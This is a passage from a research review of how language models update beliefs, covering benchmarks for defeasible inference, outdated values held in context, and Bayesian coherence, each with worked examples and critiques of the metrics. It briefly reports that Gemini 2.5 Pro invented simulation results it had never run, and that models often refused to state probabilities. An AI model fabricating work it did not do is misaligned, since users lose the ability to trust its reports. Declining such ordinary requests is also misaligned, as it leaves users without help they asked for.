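Most older datasets add information instead of withdrawing it. Rudinger and colleagues published one in 2020 for defeasible inference, in which an extra sentence strengthens or weakens a conclusion. For instance, "the dog is wet" supports "it is raining" less strongly once we learn that the dog has just been swimming.

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, introduced a dataset called Belief-R, based on an experiment that the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989. A model reads that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should infer that she will study late. The model then reads one of two further premises:

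- She will study late in the library if it stays open. Most people now answer that she may or may not study late, because the library might close.
- She will study late in the library if she has textbooks to read. Most people keep the original conclusion, because textbooks are just another reason to go.

The test averages a model's accuracy on these two kinds of cases. Of about 30 models, the best reached only around 50%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help significantly. A model that always kept its first conclusion would also score 50%, getting every case of the second kind right and every case of the first kind wrong. So would a model that always switched to "may or may not". Wilie and colleagues also found that models that did well on one kind usually did badly on the other.

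The Belief-R paper's conclusion that the models are incapable of revising their beliefs is too strong. The prompt asks what "necessarily had to follow" from the premises. In classical logic, she will study late in both cases, because the new premise contradicts nothing and the old premises still entail the conclusion. The vacuity postulate gives the same result. A model that applied logic strictly would therefore score zero on the cases where the correct answer in Belief-R is a changed conclusion. Those cases measure whether a model reads an unstated condition into a sentence as most people do. That is a useful skill, because much everyday reasoning is defeasible. But to test it, the prompt should have asked which conclusion was reasonable.

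Later datasets use general statements that tolerate exceptions, which makes the intended reading clearer. Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, built about 95,000 questions on whether a subtype inherits a property from its parent type. Sparrows, for example, inherit flight from birds, but penguins don't. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 28 models on 20 problems, including the pattern "Fs are G; a is not G; therefore a is not F". If birds fly and Pip doesn't, we can reasonably infer that Pip is not a bird. Learning that Pip is a penguin defeats the inference, but "birds fly" is still an acceptable generalisation.

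### Outdated values in the context

Unlike a database, a conversation keeps an old address after the user gives a new one, so the model has to disregard the old address in the text it reads. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) study this kind of revision with a benchmark called CICM (Controlled In-Context Memory). They call an answer a "stale binding" when it gives an old value of the right variable, such as "gluten-free" after the user has switched to a Mediterranean diet.

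In the simplest version, a prompt repeatedly assigns new values to one variable among unrelated lines. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors on this task, 331 were old values. Prompt length alone doesn't explain such errors, since GPT-4o made mistakes when the prompt contained 64 old values but none on equally long prompts without reassignments. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

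Newer models still failed on complicated records. Guo and colleagues wrote 40 warehouse and software logs, each with 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, and asked what a given slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of the 40 correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's responses reached the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed the final contents.

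The logs are harder than disregarding an old address because each move depends on the ones before it, so one mistake can make the final answer wrong. The perfect scores on the final lists show that the models understood the question, but not whether their errors on the logs came from stale binding or from mistakes in a long calculation. A smaller comparison of 17 logs comes closer to separating these causes. Opus was right on 12 when operations took effect only after a later line confirmed them, and on 16 when each log stated the effects where they happened.

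For smaller open models, the experimenters could look for the current value inside the network. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, a probe on its final layer still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%. The information was evidently present, but the model's answer didn't use it. The proposed explanation is attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier parts of the text. In a simplified one-layer network, the chance of copying the current value is

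P(current) = exp(s) / [exp(s) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ)]

where s is the attention score of the current value and s₁ to sₖ are the scores of the k old ones. If all the scores are equal and there are nine old values, the current value has a chance of only 10%. Each further reassignment lowers the chance, even though the current value's own score stays the same.

Consistent with this, shifting attention towards the current value raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple questions from 41.7% to 88.6% without retraining. The method needs a separate program to identify the current value first, so it is more useful as evidence for the explanation than as a solution to the problem. For some models, adding that value to the prompt as a reminder worked even better. Qwen2.5-3B reached 99.3% accuracy with the reminder, compared with 95.2% with the shift in attention.

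### Keeping track of what the evidence leaves open

In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) test stability and revision together as what they call contextual belief management. In their benchmark, BeliefTrack, a model gets a fixed list of hypotheses and must say after each piece of evidence which ones remain possible. A program computes the correct set, so the test needs no human judges.

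In one of its two tasks, the hypotheses are rules about triples of numbers; the other task concerns faults in an electrical circuit. Suppose the candidate rules include "ascending order" and "sum greater than 10", and a message states that the hidden rule accepts 3, 8, 1. That excludes "ascending order". If a later message corrects this to say that the hidden rule rejects the triple, "ascending order" becomes possible again and "sum greater than 10" is excluded, since the sum is 12. As in Doyle's system, withdrawing the evidence must restore whatever it had excluded.

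BeliefTrack counts three kinds of failure:

- **Failed Stay:** the model gives a wrong set after evidence that only repeats what it already knew.
- **Failed Update:** the model gives a wrong set after a correction.
- **Failed Isolation:** the model gives the right set without irrelevant remarks in the conversation, but a wrong one with them.

The table shows failure rates in percent for Qwen3.5-9B. For the middle column, the prompt described the whole procedure, including restoring hypotheses after a correction. For the last column, the experimenters trained the model by reinforcement learning on the number task alone, rewarding it for how closely its set matched the correct one.

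| Task and failure | Untrained | With detailed prompt | Trained on number rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers: Stay | 47.0 | 49.0 | 6.0 |
| Numbers: Update | 60.0 | 69.0 | 8.0 |
| Numbers: Isolation | 83.7 | 81.4 | 18.6 |
| Circuits: Stay | 43.2 | 47.4 | 20.0 |
| Circuits: Update | 62.7 | 63.5 | 21.4 |
| Circuits: Isolation | 95.4 | 81.4 | 34.9 |

These rates overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong, because an example counts as failed if *any* of several repeated runs fails. A model that failed each run independently with 20% probability would fail 49% of examples over three runs. The label "Failed Stay" can also mislead, because a model that reached a wrong set early and never moved from it would count as failing to stay, even though it was stable but inaccurate.

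As in the support-withdrawal study, training helped a lot, while instructions had little effect. Unlike in that study, much of the gain from training carried over to a task the model hadn't trained on. The two BeliefTrack tasks are much more alike than the earlier study's tasks of choosing a candidate and checking a logical argument, since both require the model to cross hypotheses off a list and put them back. The training also reduced Failed Isolation, although no training example contained irrelevant remarks. Qwen3.5-9B was tested for this on only 43 examples per task, but the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, tested on 100, improved in the same way.

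BeliefTrack defines in advance what counts as evidence, but real conversations have no such definition. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters too aggressively may stop responding to legitimate feedback. A user who writes "hm, I think I misread that meter" has withdrawn a premise, even if the message looks like an expression of doubt.

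## Whether updates fit the model's own probabilities

In BeliefTrack, a program can compute which hypotheses remain possible. Most evidence, though, only makes a hypothesis more or less probable, and often nobody knows by how much. A tester can still check whether a model's update agrees with its other probabilities, because Bayes's rule connects four numbers that the model itself can supply.

Suppose a parcel is late, and a model gives these answers in separate conversations:

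- The probability that the parcel is lost is 0.20.
- If it is lost, the probability of five days without a tracking update is 0.90.
- If it is not lost, that probability is 0.30.
- Given five days without an update, the probability that the parcel is lost is 0.70.

The first three answers imply a value for the fourth. The prior odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.30, or 3. The implied posterior odds are therefore 0.75, a probability of 0.43. The model's fourth answer was 0.70, which would require a likelihood ratio of about 9.3.

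The tester can see that these answers conflict without knowing what happened to the parcel, but can't tell from the conflict which answer is wrong. All four would be consistent if the third were 0.10 instead of 0.30, or if the prior were 0.44 instead of 0.20.

### Diabetes predictions in two stages

Pal and colleagues ran this check on 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset, with the same seven models as in their betting experiment. They randomly divided each patient's measurements into two groups. The model saw the first group, perhaps the number of pregnancies and the blood glucose level, and answered "T" or "F" to whether the patient would be classified as diabetic. The probabilities of those two tokens gave the prior. The model then saw the remaining measurements in a second turn and answered again, which gave the posterior. (The experimenters also tried asking for stated probabilities,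 but the models often refused to give them.)

They also elicited the two likelihoods, computed the posterior they implied, and averaged the squared difference between the implied and elicited posteriors. They call this a Brier score, although it compares two of the model's own probabilities instead of a forecast and an outcome. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score, 0.06, and the other six models scored between 0.11 and 0.25. The square roots of 0.06 and 0.25 are about 0.24 and 0.50, which they describe as mismatches of 24% and 50%.

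A square root of this kind gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average gap. According to the paper's abstract, the average difference is no more than 30% for any model. If that figure and the 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash are both right, this model's two posteriors must have been nearly equal for most patients and almost completely opposed for the rest. This would be unsurprising, because probabilities read from a single token are often close to 0 or 1.

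The likelihoods are the weakest part of the experiment. The second stage usually reveals several measurements at once, such as blood pressure, age and body mass index. Any exact combination is rare among people with or without diabetes, so the model has to compare two tiny probabilities. The paper's main text gives the formula for the implied posterior but doesn't explain how the models supplied these likelihoods.

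Pal and colleagues also compared the elicited probabilities with the actual diagnoses, a test that doesn't depend on the likelihoods. For every model except GPT-4o, the posterior, elicited after the model had seen more of the patient's record, predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the prior. This may be because the extra measurements made the models more confident without making them right more often, and the Brier score penalises confident mistakes heavily.

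The implied posterior also predicted better than the elicited one for the same six models. This doesn't show that the likelihoods contained useful information. If a model had given equal likelihoods for every patient, its implied posterior would have been its prior, which also predicted better than the elicited posterior.

### Likelihoods that distort the comparison

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) show how much a single likelihood can matter. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. After asking for the probability of each arrangement, they told the models that one of the two had recently performed surgery and asked again. They also asked the models to estimate what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

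In at least 99% of trials, the models answered that exactly 0% of nurses operate. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so under Bayes's rule any nonzero prior that the person who operated is the doctor must rise to certainty. If a model had answered 1% for nurses and 50% for doctors, the ratio would have been 50, and a prior of 0.5 would have risen to 0.98.

The order of the questions also affected the result. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were exactly 1 when it estimated the likelihoods first, but the median posterior was 0.95 when it estimated them last. A tester using the first order would conclude that Claude updates perfectly, while one using the second would find a gap. That gap is 5 percentage points in probability but infinite in log-odds. Vitali and Banaji reasonably treat such differences as minute and describe both models as near-optimal on this task.

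A model can pass this check without learning anything, just as a frozen model can pass a test of stability. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.30 to five days without a tracking update, whether or not the parcel is lost. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so keeping the posterior at the prior of 0.20 is coherent. A model that treated all evidence as uninformative would therefore get a perfect score. Excluding such cases, as Betz and Richardson did, requires a judgment from outside the model about which evidence should matter.

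### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

A tester can read likelihoods from the model's predictions of text instead of asking for them. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) does this with short passages in which a speaker reveals a preference. One passage mentions a conversation about literature and continues "My favourite author is". The priors are the probabilities the model then assigns to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen". The posteriors are the probabilities it assigns to the same names when the passage also says that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The likelihoods are the probabilities it assigns to the sentence about social observers when the passage names the favourite author first.

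Let c₁ and c₂ be two possible authors and x the evidence. The expected and observed updates are

expected = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

When a Bayesian reasoner sees new evidence, its log odds between two hypotheses change by the log likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between a model's actual change in log odds and the log likelihood ratio from its own probabilities, calculated over many pairs of hypotheses and pieces of evidence. The dataset had 6,460 comparisons in ten categories. The experimenters computed each probability in a separate run so that no answer could influence another.

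The table shows the smallest and largest models listed for three of the five families. "Slope" is how much the observed update rises for each unit of expected update, and "same direction" is how often the two updates favoured the same author.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
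| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Across all the models tested, the BCC correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count. It also rose with scores on four of six capability benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science and difficult mathematics. The trends for the other two benchmarks and for the amount of training were positive but not statistically significant.

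BCC is a correlation, so a high value doesn't show that updates are the right size. A model that always changed its log-odds by half the correct amount would have a BCC of 1. The slopes show that all the models updated less than their own likelihoods implied. With Qwen's slope of 0.48, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 typically multiplies the odds by only about 3.

Imran and colleagues say it is unclear why the models under-updated. Part of the shortfall may come from measurement. The probability of a whole sentence depends on its phrasing as well as its meaning, so the expected update is a noisy measure of how strong the evidence is. This noise flattens a line fitted with the expected update on the horizontal axis, and it lowers the correlation. If phrasing affects larger models' probabilities less, their BCC could be higher even if they handled the evidence no better.

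Fluri and colleagues found in an earlier study that Bayesian consistency did not improve between GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect this is because the study measured the size of errors, which can penalise a model for more confident predictions. Suppose one model's evidence implies an update of 0.1 and it moves by 0.05, while another's implies an update of 3 and it moves by 2. The second model's error is twenty times as large, although it made two-thirds of the required change and the first made only half. It is best to report both the correlation and the size of the error, because the correlation misses updates that are uniformly too small, and the error can be small for models that hardly move.

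The BCC study covers only pre-trained models of up to about 15 billion parameters, with no training to follow instructions or to reason. The trend with size may not continue in today's much larger models.

### Updating over long games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used the BCC to track updates in three games where a player has to infer something hidden. In the simplest, two players repeatedly choose action A or B, and the opponent is one of two types that choose A with different probabilities. The others were a version of poker with hidden cards and The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know a secret word and tries to blend in. The paper tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

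The experimenters asked the models for their beliefs and also estimated those beliefs with probes on the models' activations. The probe-based beliefs were more accurate than the reported ones in most settings, and early in the games their updates were also much closer to Bayesian. But their BCC fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the A-or-B game and by the third turn of the other two games. The BCC of the reported beliefs also declined. In the A-or-B game, Llama's probe-based updates began at about the right size, with a slope near 1, and later became too small.

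To see why the updates should not shrink in later rounds, suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and the other 40% of the time. Each A then doubles the odds in favour of the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12. A model that tracked only the share of A's would react less over time, because each new action changes the share less as the rounds add up. Sobotka and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they find that what the probe recovers about an opponent's strategy is close to a simple action frequency.

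In the A-or-B game, the expected updates were based on the opponents' real probabilities, not the model's own. A low BCC there can therefore mean that the model misjudged how informative an action is, even if it updated consistently with that misjudgment. The early results suggest that the models can use the opponents' probabilities, since a model that always misjudged them would have had a low BCC from the start. Filbry and colleagues also found that models answering without reasoning do not stay probabilistically consistent as experimental results accumulate.

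The beliefs were still useful even though the models updated them incoherently. In the A-or-B game, the models would have earned higher payoffs in about 95% of games if they had chosen the best action given the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy.

### Incoherent updates that predict better

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways for a model to update its beliefs on evidence. It measured each by its information processing gap, which is how far it deviates from Bayesian updating. Some approaches produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a heuristic the model had learned in training. The heuristic updates often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation did.

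Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately. In the parcel example, suppose five days without a tracking update are really nine times as probable for a lost parcel. The model's stated likelihoods of 0.90 and 0.30 are then wrong, because their ratio is only three. With a prior of 0.20, the correct ratio gives a posterior of about 0.69, so the model's incoherent answer of 0.70 is nearly right and the coherent answer of 0.43 is far too low. The model may have learned from many stories about lost parcels what to conclude when tracking stops, without being able to state the likelihoods that justify the conclusion.

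In the diabetes experiment, by contrast, the implied posteriors usually predicted better than the elicited ones. A developer therefore can't assume that replacing a model's stated posterior with the calculated one will improve its forecasts. That depends on whether the model is better at estimating the prior and likelihoods or the posterior itself, which the developer can find out only by comparing both posteriors with real outcomes.

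The size of a gap also depends on how it is measured. In 1988 the statistician Arnold Zellner described Bayes's rule as a way of processing information that turns a prior and a likelihood into a posterior while conserving the total amount of information. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that this conservation applies to a particular numerical measure of information, and that comparisons between updating rules depend on which measure is chosen. Similarly, the gap in the surgery experiment is small in probability but infinite in log-odds.

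### The Martingale Score

Tests based on the martingale property (changes in credence should average zero, whatever the present credence) don't require likelihoods. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the idea to artificial data such as coin tosses. After a series of tosses, a model's forecast for the next one should equal its average forecast for a toss further ahead. Kim and colleagues report that the language models tested violated the property.

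He and colleagues turned the property into a score for ordinary reasoning. For each question they recorded a prior credence b and the later change Δb, and then fitted a straight line across many questions:

Δb = M × b + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A Bayesian reasoner should have a score of about zero. If the score is positive, credences that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, a credence that starts at 0.80 will on average move 0.05 further up than one that starts at 0.30.

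The questions came from three sources:

- **Forecasting:** questions about future events from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket.
- **Opinions:** statements from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds.
- **Peer review:** decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and the reviewers' arguments.

Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o then judged how strongly each stage of the resulting text supported the claim.

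When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for peer review and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are per reasoning step, so the effect can build up over a long answer. In debates about forecasting questions, however, 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

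Instructions made little difference to the average score, which was 0.082 when the prompt told models to favour their first opinion, 0.072 when it encouraged critical thinking, and 0.075 with no such prompt. The three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning all occurred in peer review with the prompt to favour the first opinion, even though the experimenters had expected that prompt to increase entrenchment.

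In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions. With step-by-step reasoning, a score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than that of always answering 0.5, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse. He et al. acknowledge that they did not show this link for peer review, and suggest that acceptance decisions may be too noisy a measure of correctness.

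A positive score can come from caution rather than stubbornness, because models often open an answer tentatively and commit themselves later. If the judge rates the openings of two answers at 0.40 and 0.60 and their endings at 0.20 and 0.80, the score is strongly positive, even if the model has just stated its view more clearly. This still violates the martingale property, because the model could have expressed the stronger view at the start. But in that case the problem is an underconfident opening, and encouraging the model to doubt its first opinion would make that problem worse.

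The models also did not search for outside evidence while reasoning, so the scores don't measure how they respond to new facts.

### Noisy and discarded priors

Errors in measuring the prior push the Martingale Score downwards. Suppose a model's credence stays at 0.60, but the judge mistakenly rates the opening at 0.70. When the judge later gives the correct rating, the credence seems to have fallen from 0.70 to 0.60. If the first rating is too low, the credence seems to rise. Both errors make the slope more negative because the measured prior is on both sides of the equation, as b on one side and subtracted in Δb on the other.

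If the errors in the prior are independent of everything else, the measured score is approximately

M = β(1 − λ) − λ

where β is the slope without measurement error and λ is the share of the variation in measured priors that comes from error. With a true slope of 0.10 and λ of 10%, the measured score is 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, and the entrenchment disappears. The effect is smaller if the judge makes the same mistake at both stages, since the mistake then cancels out of Δb. Independent errors therefore can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and may even have made them too low. But a score near zero, like those in the forecasting debates, is weak evidence that a model is free of entrenchment.

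This also affects a later study, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, which reached a different conclusion. Reasoning models proposed batches of experiments, received the results, and proposed more. A judge model estimated their beliefs from the reasoning text, and the experimenters derived a second estimate from the options the models chose. The two estimates agreed closely. The models seemed to overwrite most of their prior beliefs after the first results, and neither the Martingale Score nor a second statistic showed entrenchment.

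The second statistic, excess movement, compares how much credences move with how much uncertainty they resolve. Movement is usually the sum of squared changes, and uncertainty is p(1 − p) for a credence p. A credence that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5 has moved by 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 but resolved no uncertainty. For a Bayesian reasoner, movement and resolved uncertainty are equal on average, so a model that keeps swinging like this is overreacting. Measurement error also increases apparent movement, so both statistics are better at detecting entrenchment than at ruling it out. Because the two estimates agree, error is less likely to explain the whole result. The models were also responding to new data, unlike those in the reasoning experiment, so both findings could be right.

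Whether models discard their priors matters in practice for *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), a system that searches datasets for results that surprise a language model. The system asks the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, runs an experiment, and asks again with the results in the prompt. It then pools the "true" and "false" answers from both rounds to form the posterior. It records a surprise when the average belief crosses a threshold, usually 0.5.

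Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the experiment and 9 times out of 30 afterwards. The system starts the "true" and "false" counts at one and adds both sets of answers, so the belief falls from 25/32, or 0.78, to 34/62, or 0.55. The system records no surprise, although 70% of the model's new answers are "false". Adding the counts makes sense if the new answers reflect only the results, because the prior still has to be included. If the new answers already reflect the prior, the system counts it twice.

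Experts agreed that about two-thirds of the discoveries the system classed as surprising were surprising, so the method works for finding such results. It is less suitable for measuring how far the model's credence should move. When both rounds have the same number of answers, the recorded belief can move only about halfway from the old answers to the new ones, however decisive the experiment was.

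## Whether updates reach the correct probabilities

A model can update consistently with its own likelihoods and still reach the wrong probability, because those likelihoods may be wrong. To reach the correct probability, a model needs to be able to calculate a posterior from a known prior and known likelihoods, and to judge how strong evidence is when no likelihoods are given.

Suppose a doctor tells a model that 2% of patients have an infection, and that a test is positive for 90% of infected patients and 5% of the others. The model only has to calculate that a patient who tests positive has a 27% chance of being infected. If the doctor instead mentions that the patient has a cough and recently visited a farm, the model must estimate how much more common those facts are among infected patients than among others. In the experiments of 2026, models with reasoning and a programming tool did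 such calculations almost perfectly, but stronger models still judged real evidence poorly.

### Calculating with known likelihoods

Filbry and colleagues tested how well models calculate probabilities, using a simulated laboratory called ProteinWorld. Each world has eight classes of protein with invented names, so a model can't rely on what it knows about biology. Each protein has eight hidden attributes, which vary within each class. Six experiments are available, and their readings depend on those attributes. The prompt states the prior and all the probability distributions. After each experiment, the model gives a probability for every class.

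The hidden attributes make the calculation harder than the doctor's. To find out how probable a reading is for a class, the model has to average over all the attribute values a protein of that class might have. This average has an exact formula in the simple version of ProteinWorld but not in the hard version, where the model has to approximate it, for example by drawing many random attribute values and averaging the results (a Monte Carlo simulation).

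The experimenters compared the model's posterior with the correct one using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over classes of P(correct) × log [P(correct) / P(model)]

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the correct probabilities for three classes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a divergence of about 0.09, using natural logarithms. A model that assigns 0.9, 0 and 0.1 is equally far off on the first class, but its divergence is about 2.3, because it assigns 0 to a class whose correct probability is 0.2. The experimenters replaced zeros with one in a million to keep the divergence finite. They chose this measure because discarding a true hypothesis does more harm in science than being slow to discard a false one.

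The other task was 20 Questions, in which the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. The game has no fixed list of candidates, and nobody can supply exact likelihoods for every question about every animal, so the reference posterior uses the model's own likelihoods, as in the late parcel example. Unlike ProteinWorld, the game therefore tests the model's consistency rather than whether it finds the correct posterior.

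To measure how much bad updates hurt performance, the experimenters also ran a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments or questions, and compared the final probabilities that the agent and the models gave to the true answer. Without reasoning, all five models tested gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than the agent did on both tasks. Some weaker models ended 20 Questions with almost no probability on the right animal. In ProteinWorld, the newer models often identified the most probable class but gave it too much or too little probability. The gap reflects both bad updates and poor choices of experiment, because a model with bad beliefs also chooses less informative experiments.

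Reasoning removed most of the gap in the three models that supported it. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their divergence was close to zero regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes, even though the models typically spent thousands of tokens rechecking answers that were already correct. In 20 Questions, reasoning helped all three models, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

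Reasoning alone wasn't enough for the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and recognised that no exact solution existed, but then either used a crude approximation or invented results from a simulation it had not run. Once the experimenters let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation, and both its divergence and its gap to the Bayesian agent fell nearly to zero. A user who reads "after 100,000 simulated samples" should therefore check that the model could run simulations.

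These results weaken the case for systems such as BED-LLM, which fix much of the probability model outside the language model on the assumption that it will update badly. Recent reasoning models performed about as well on the task when Filbry and colleagues let them do the whole update. But the evidence comes from only 40 runs per task, and the test of code execution covers a single model.

### Inferring a hidden quantity and predicting from it

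A posterior is often only an intermediate step towards a prediction. For example, a film service that has worked out what kind of viewer someone is still has to predict how they will rate a particular film. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested both steps in seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using token probabilities to measure the models' beliefs without letting them reason first.

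The simplest task has no second step. The model sees up to 100 flips of a biased coin and predicts the next one. If it starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, the probability of heads after t flips with h heads should be

P(heads) = (h + 1) / (t + 2)

After 15 heads in 20 flips, for example, a uniform prior gives a probability of 16/22, or about 0.73, that the next flip is heads. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Samanta and colleagues interpret the extreme values as over-updating. But the instruction was to "Predict the next flip", and the best prediction for a coin that favours heads is always "heads". A model could put 95% of its token probability on that answer while correctly estimating that the coin lands heads 73% of the time.

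In the film task, the prompt describes four types of viewer by their average ratings, with labels in place of film titles and genres. The model receives 50 ratings from a new viewer, infers the viewer's type and predicts a rating for another film. The measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones. The table gives it in percent, so 0 is a perfect match.

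| Model | Distance for viewer's type | Distance for next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

In both families, the larger model was better at inferring the type but further from the Bayesian prediction of the rating. A model can be further from the correct probabilities and still be better at identifying the most likely rating. Suppose the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20. A model that has no information and gives every rating 0.20 has a distance of 25%, while one that correctly identifies four stars as the most likely rating and puts all its probability there has a distance of 60%. The models also had less information than the Bayesian reference, which used the spread of each type's ratings around the average.

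Stronger evidence for the gap comes from prompts that named the type the model had inferred. This should have made no difference if the model was already using the type, but it improved several models' rating predictions. The same thing happened when models assessed how urgently a simulated patient needed care. As the conversation went on, the best models gave about 80% probability to the patient's actual way of reporting symptoms, such as exaggerating or playing them down, but their errors about urgency hardly changed. Stating the inferred style in the prompt improved the urgency assessments of several medium and large models.

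Even when the simulated patient reported symptoms accurately, five of the seven models gave the correct urgency level a lower final probability after talking with the patient than after reading the same symptoms, by 5 to 17 percentage points. In a similar test on disputes from Reddit, models gave a lower probability that a poster was at fault after talking with the poster than after reading the same facts. Because the facts stayed the same, these are failures of stability under fixed premises as well as of accuracy.

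### Judging real biological evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* uses published experiments, whereas in all the tasks above the experimenters either stated the likelihoods or controlled how the evidence was produced. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 training hypotheses and 6,000 test hypotheses, divided equally among three fields: the effects of drugs on gene activity in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits. The model receives up to 16 related results and outputs a probability that a hidden experiment supports the hypothesis.

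One hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a particular gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. Among the evidence, the drug lowered the gene's activity in a line of lung cells and raised it by a similar amount in a line of skin cells. Another drug had no clear effect on the gene in the stomach cells. No formula gives the probability of these results under the hypothesis. (The hidden experiment did support it.)

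Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 would rate the supported one higher about 74% and 75% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet their Brier scores were 0.288 and 0.277, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Claude did better than 0.25 on genetic variants, scoring 0.202. The paper's scores come from queries made in July and August 2026, so they don't cover later releases.

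A model can rank hypotheses well and still have a poor Brier score. Suppose it gives every supported hypothesis a probability of 0.3 and every unsupported one 0.1. It ranks every supported hypothesis above every unsupported one, but its squared errors are 0.49 and 0.01, which average 0.25. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude also stated probabilities that were generally too low, though the problem was milder than in this example.

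Some of this error comes from the benchmark's design. EDB-Bio is balanced so that half of its hypotheses are true, whereas the source data are imbalanced. A model that expects most combinations of drug, gene and cell line to show no strong effect may have a prior that is sensible for biology but wrong for this test. Telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

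The paper also adjusted each model's probabilities with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. It chose the constants separately for each field, using hypotheses whose outcomes were known. The adjustment improved GPT-5.6-Sol's Brier score to 0.206 and Claude's to 0.200, with almost no effect on ranking. The models' stated probabilities therefore contained useful information but were on the wrong scale.

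### The size of each update

To judge updates separately from the prior, EDB-Bio uses the weight of evidence, which it measures in decibans (dB):

weight = 10 × log₁₀ (odds after / odds before)

Ten decibans of evidence multiply the odds by 10, and 3 decibans roughly double them. The scratches around the museum's keyhole had a likelihood ratio of 4, so they provide about 6 decibans.

The paper checks whether updates are the right size by comparing them with what turned out to be true. Suppose a model often raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.80, an update of 6 dB. If its updates are calibrated, the odds that these hypotheses are true should be four times the odds for hypotheses that also started at 0.50 but whose probability hardly moved. If the odds are only twice as high, the evidence justified only 3 dB, and the model's update was twice as large as it should have been.

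The paper makes this comparison for updates of different sizes, within groups of similar starting beliefs, and fits a line to the results. The slope β is 1 when updates are the right size, below 1 when they are too large and above 1 when they are too small. In the example, β is 0.5.

Every model tested had a slope below 1. The open model Qwen3-30B, answering without reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, which means its updates were almost eight times too large. The best specially trained model had a slope of 0.89, and the slopes of GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude fell between these two values.

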